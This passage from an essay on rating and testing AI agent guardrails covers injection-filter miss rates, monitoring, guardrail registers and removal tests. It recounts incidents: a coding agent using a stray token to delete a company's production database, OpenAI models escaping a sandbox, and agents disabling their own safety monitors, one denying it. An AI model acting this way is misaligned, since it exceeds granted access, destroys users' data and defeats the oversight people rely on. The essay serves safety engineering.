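A formal target forces a company to decide who must meet it. Without one, that responsibility is easy to overlook. In *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*, Hunter (2026) found 26 places in 90 days of American company filings where "guardrails" appeared within seven words of "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She points out that the word doesn't specify who should build them. At the invoice company, the filter's supplier maintains the model, the IT department installed it, and the finance department benefits from it. If the filter deteriorates, each may assume that another is monitoring it.

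Without an expected miss rate, the company can't tell whether four misses in a week are normal, so it can't set a sensible alarm for a failing filter. Suppose it sends 20 new staged attacks through its filter every week. A filter that misses 5% of attacks will miss one a week on average, and a filter that misses 20% will miss four. If the alarm sounds at four or more misses in a week, a filter working at the expected 5% will set it off by chance about once in 63 weeks. If an update raises the miss rate to 20%, the alarm has about a 93% chance of sounding within three weeks. Twenty attacks a week are therefore enough to notice a serious decline, though too few to demonstrate a strict target quickly.

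An alarm also needs someone who has to act on it. In the detailed part of their study, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of failed runs, but no response fully removed the underlying error. A typical response changed the next action but left the false belief that caused the problem. People can respond just as weakly. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance.

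### Three incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it has an interest in a high count. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, the agents almost always had access to a command line or code repository and didn't ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the company incidents it reviewed. This is probably optimistic, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command.

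#### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request destroyed the live database and made its backups unavailable in nine seconds.

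In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes the incident. The company had relied on several protections, but his account mentions no target or prior test for any of them.

| Protection | What PocketOS expected | What a test could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's prompt | The agent would not run destructive commands unless asked | The rules cannot block a request |
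| Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" | Cursor could stop calls that might destroy live data | Whether they covered a direct request to the hosting provider |
| Access token created for managing web domains | The token could change only domains | The token could delete storage |
| Backups | The company could restore lost data | Deleting the volume took the backups with it |

A rating would very probably have changed the outcome. Someone who tried to delete an empty test volume with the token would have found within minutes that it worked, and Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known. The companies disagree about why the token had such broad powers, but the test would have exposed the problem either way. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, whereas Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed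 but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway also had a guardrail that covered only deletions made on its website. Customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests.

Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* suggests that irreversible commands may have lacked an approval step because of over-reliance by whoever set up Cursor. This would be a case of hidden reliance, but the explanation is a lawyer's guess.

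The incident also supports the defenders of unrated protections. Railway keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer asks for them, and it later recovered all the data. But PocketOS had no basis for counting on those copies, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

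#### OpenAI's models leave their sandbox

OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox to contain its models during the July evaluation. It had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in a connected service. In its account, OpenAI does not state how strong an attacker the tests were meant to represent.

A rating might not have prevented the sandbox's failure, since no test is guaranteed to find unknown flaws. But it could still have limited the sandbox's validation to attackers no stronger than those used in the tests, so the company would have had to test it again before putting a more capable model inside.

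A requirement on what monitoring must cover would probably have made more difference. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

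OpenAI now requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training and evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company can run drills to test whether staff meet this limit.

#### Agents disable their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that the agents were doing routine coding work, that one denied what it had done, and that the reason is still unknown.

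A catch rate would not have revealed that the agent could turn off the monitor, because testers measure the rate while the monitor is running. A monitor could detect every dangerous action in a trial and still be useless if the agent can disable it. A rating helps here only if it also covers the monitor's independence from the agent, as the second level of R-BED's ladder does.

### What it costs to rate everything

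Rating every guardrail would take a lot of work, especially for filters that change often. Suppose a developer updates the injection filter every week, and the company wants to show each time that the filter misses no more than 1 attack in 100. The company would need 299 new staged attacks a week, or 15,548 a year, which would take about 2,600 hours to write at ten minutes each. For a target of 1 in 10, it would need 29 attacks a week and about 250 hours a year. Language models can write many of the attacks, but someone still has to check that the attacks are realistic and different enough from one another.

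The delay from retesting can be worse than the expense. If a new trial takes three days, fraudsters have three more days to use a trick the developer already knows how to block. A company that forbids untested updates to its filter may end up with a filter certified only against last month's attacks.

Organisations can also prove the wrong thing. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a way to prove that a specific open-source guardrail ran before an agent replied. The paper warns that a dishonest developer can study the guardrail, find a way to fool it, and publish misleading financial advice with a valid proof attached. Koch similarly points out that an organisation can satisfy management standards while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. Staff who must produce a rating for every filter will also be tempted to choose easy targets and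 easy tests.

These are good reasons to rate fewer guardrails, and they also count against deleting the unrated ones. A company that had to either rate its injection filter or remove it might well remove it, even if the filter stops most attacks at almost no cost. But the cost of rating doesn't justify relying on the filter without evidence, so the company needs cheaper ways to make sure it doesn't.

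### Remedies short of a full rating

#### A register of guardrails

A company can start by listing every guardrail and recording whether the safety case counts on it. Koch's method requires each control to have a named owner and a record that serves as evidence. The invoice company could add the decisions that would require someone to review the entry:

| Guardrail | Credited? | Owner | Decisions that require a review |
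|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved payees | Yes, against payments to unlisted accounts | Head of payments | Any change to the code or to who can edit the list |
| Payment limit | Yes, against large losses | Finance director | Raising the limit |
| Injection filter | No | Head of IT security | Relaxing any other measure because few attacks get through |
| Human approval | No | Head of payments | Counting on the clerk to stop payments that the check misses |
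| Stop switch | Yes, against a runaway series of payments | Head of IT operations | Giving the agent another route to the bank |

The last column is the main defence against hidden reliance. When the purchasing staff ask to let the agent add suppliers, someone reading the entry for approved payees will ask what will protect the list. If the answer is the injection filter, the company has to either credit the filter and find evidence for it or refuse the request. The register works only if people have to consult it before they change permissions, so the company should attach it to the approval process for permission changes.

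#### Removal tests

A removal test checks whether an uncredited guardrail is unnecessary. The company runs the same staged frauds against a copy of the agent connected to the bank's test environment, first with the filter and then without it. If wrongful payments stay within the tolerable level without the filter, the register correctly marks it as uncredited. If the agent can add accounts from emails, most of the frauds will succeed once the filter is off, so even 20 staged frauds would be enough to show that the agent's safety depends on it.

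Removing a guardrail can change the agent's behaviour in unintended ways. Hong and colleagues faced this problem when they compared agents with and without symbolic guardrails. Their guarded ticket-cancellation tool required a customer number as well as a ticket number, so code could check who owned the ticket. Seeing the extra field might have influenced the unguarded agent, so they gave that agent the original tool. When it tried to cancel a ticket, they returned it to the moment before that decision and asked again with the version that required a customer number. This let them detect violations without influencing the agent's earlier steps.

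The company should also test how the harness behaves when the guardrail malfunctions. It can make the filter refuse a harmless request, return unreadable text or not respond, and check that the harness holds the invoice for a person each time. Such a test could have caught the fault that produced invented answers in Magentic-One, and it doesn't require an estimate of how often the filter fails.

#### Provisional credit

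When a filter changes weekly, the developer can release an urgent fix as soon as a short test shows that it doesn't block ordinary invoices. The company then gives the new version no credit until it passes a test against the full set of attacks. This is safe only if the assurance case holds without the filter for those few days. If it doesn't, the company can lower the payment limit until that test is finished.

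For guardrails that never get a full trial, the company can cap the credit it gives them, for example at a factor of 2 for all its learned guardrails together. The cap also limits how far staff can relax other measures. With a factor of 2, staff could use a filter to justify accepting twice as many attempts at the same payment limit. They could not use it to justify letting the agent edit the approved list, because the filter alone would then have to stop all but about 1 attempt in 42.
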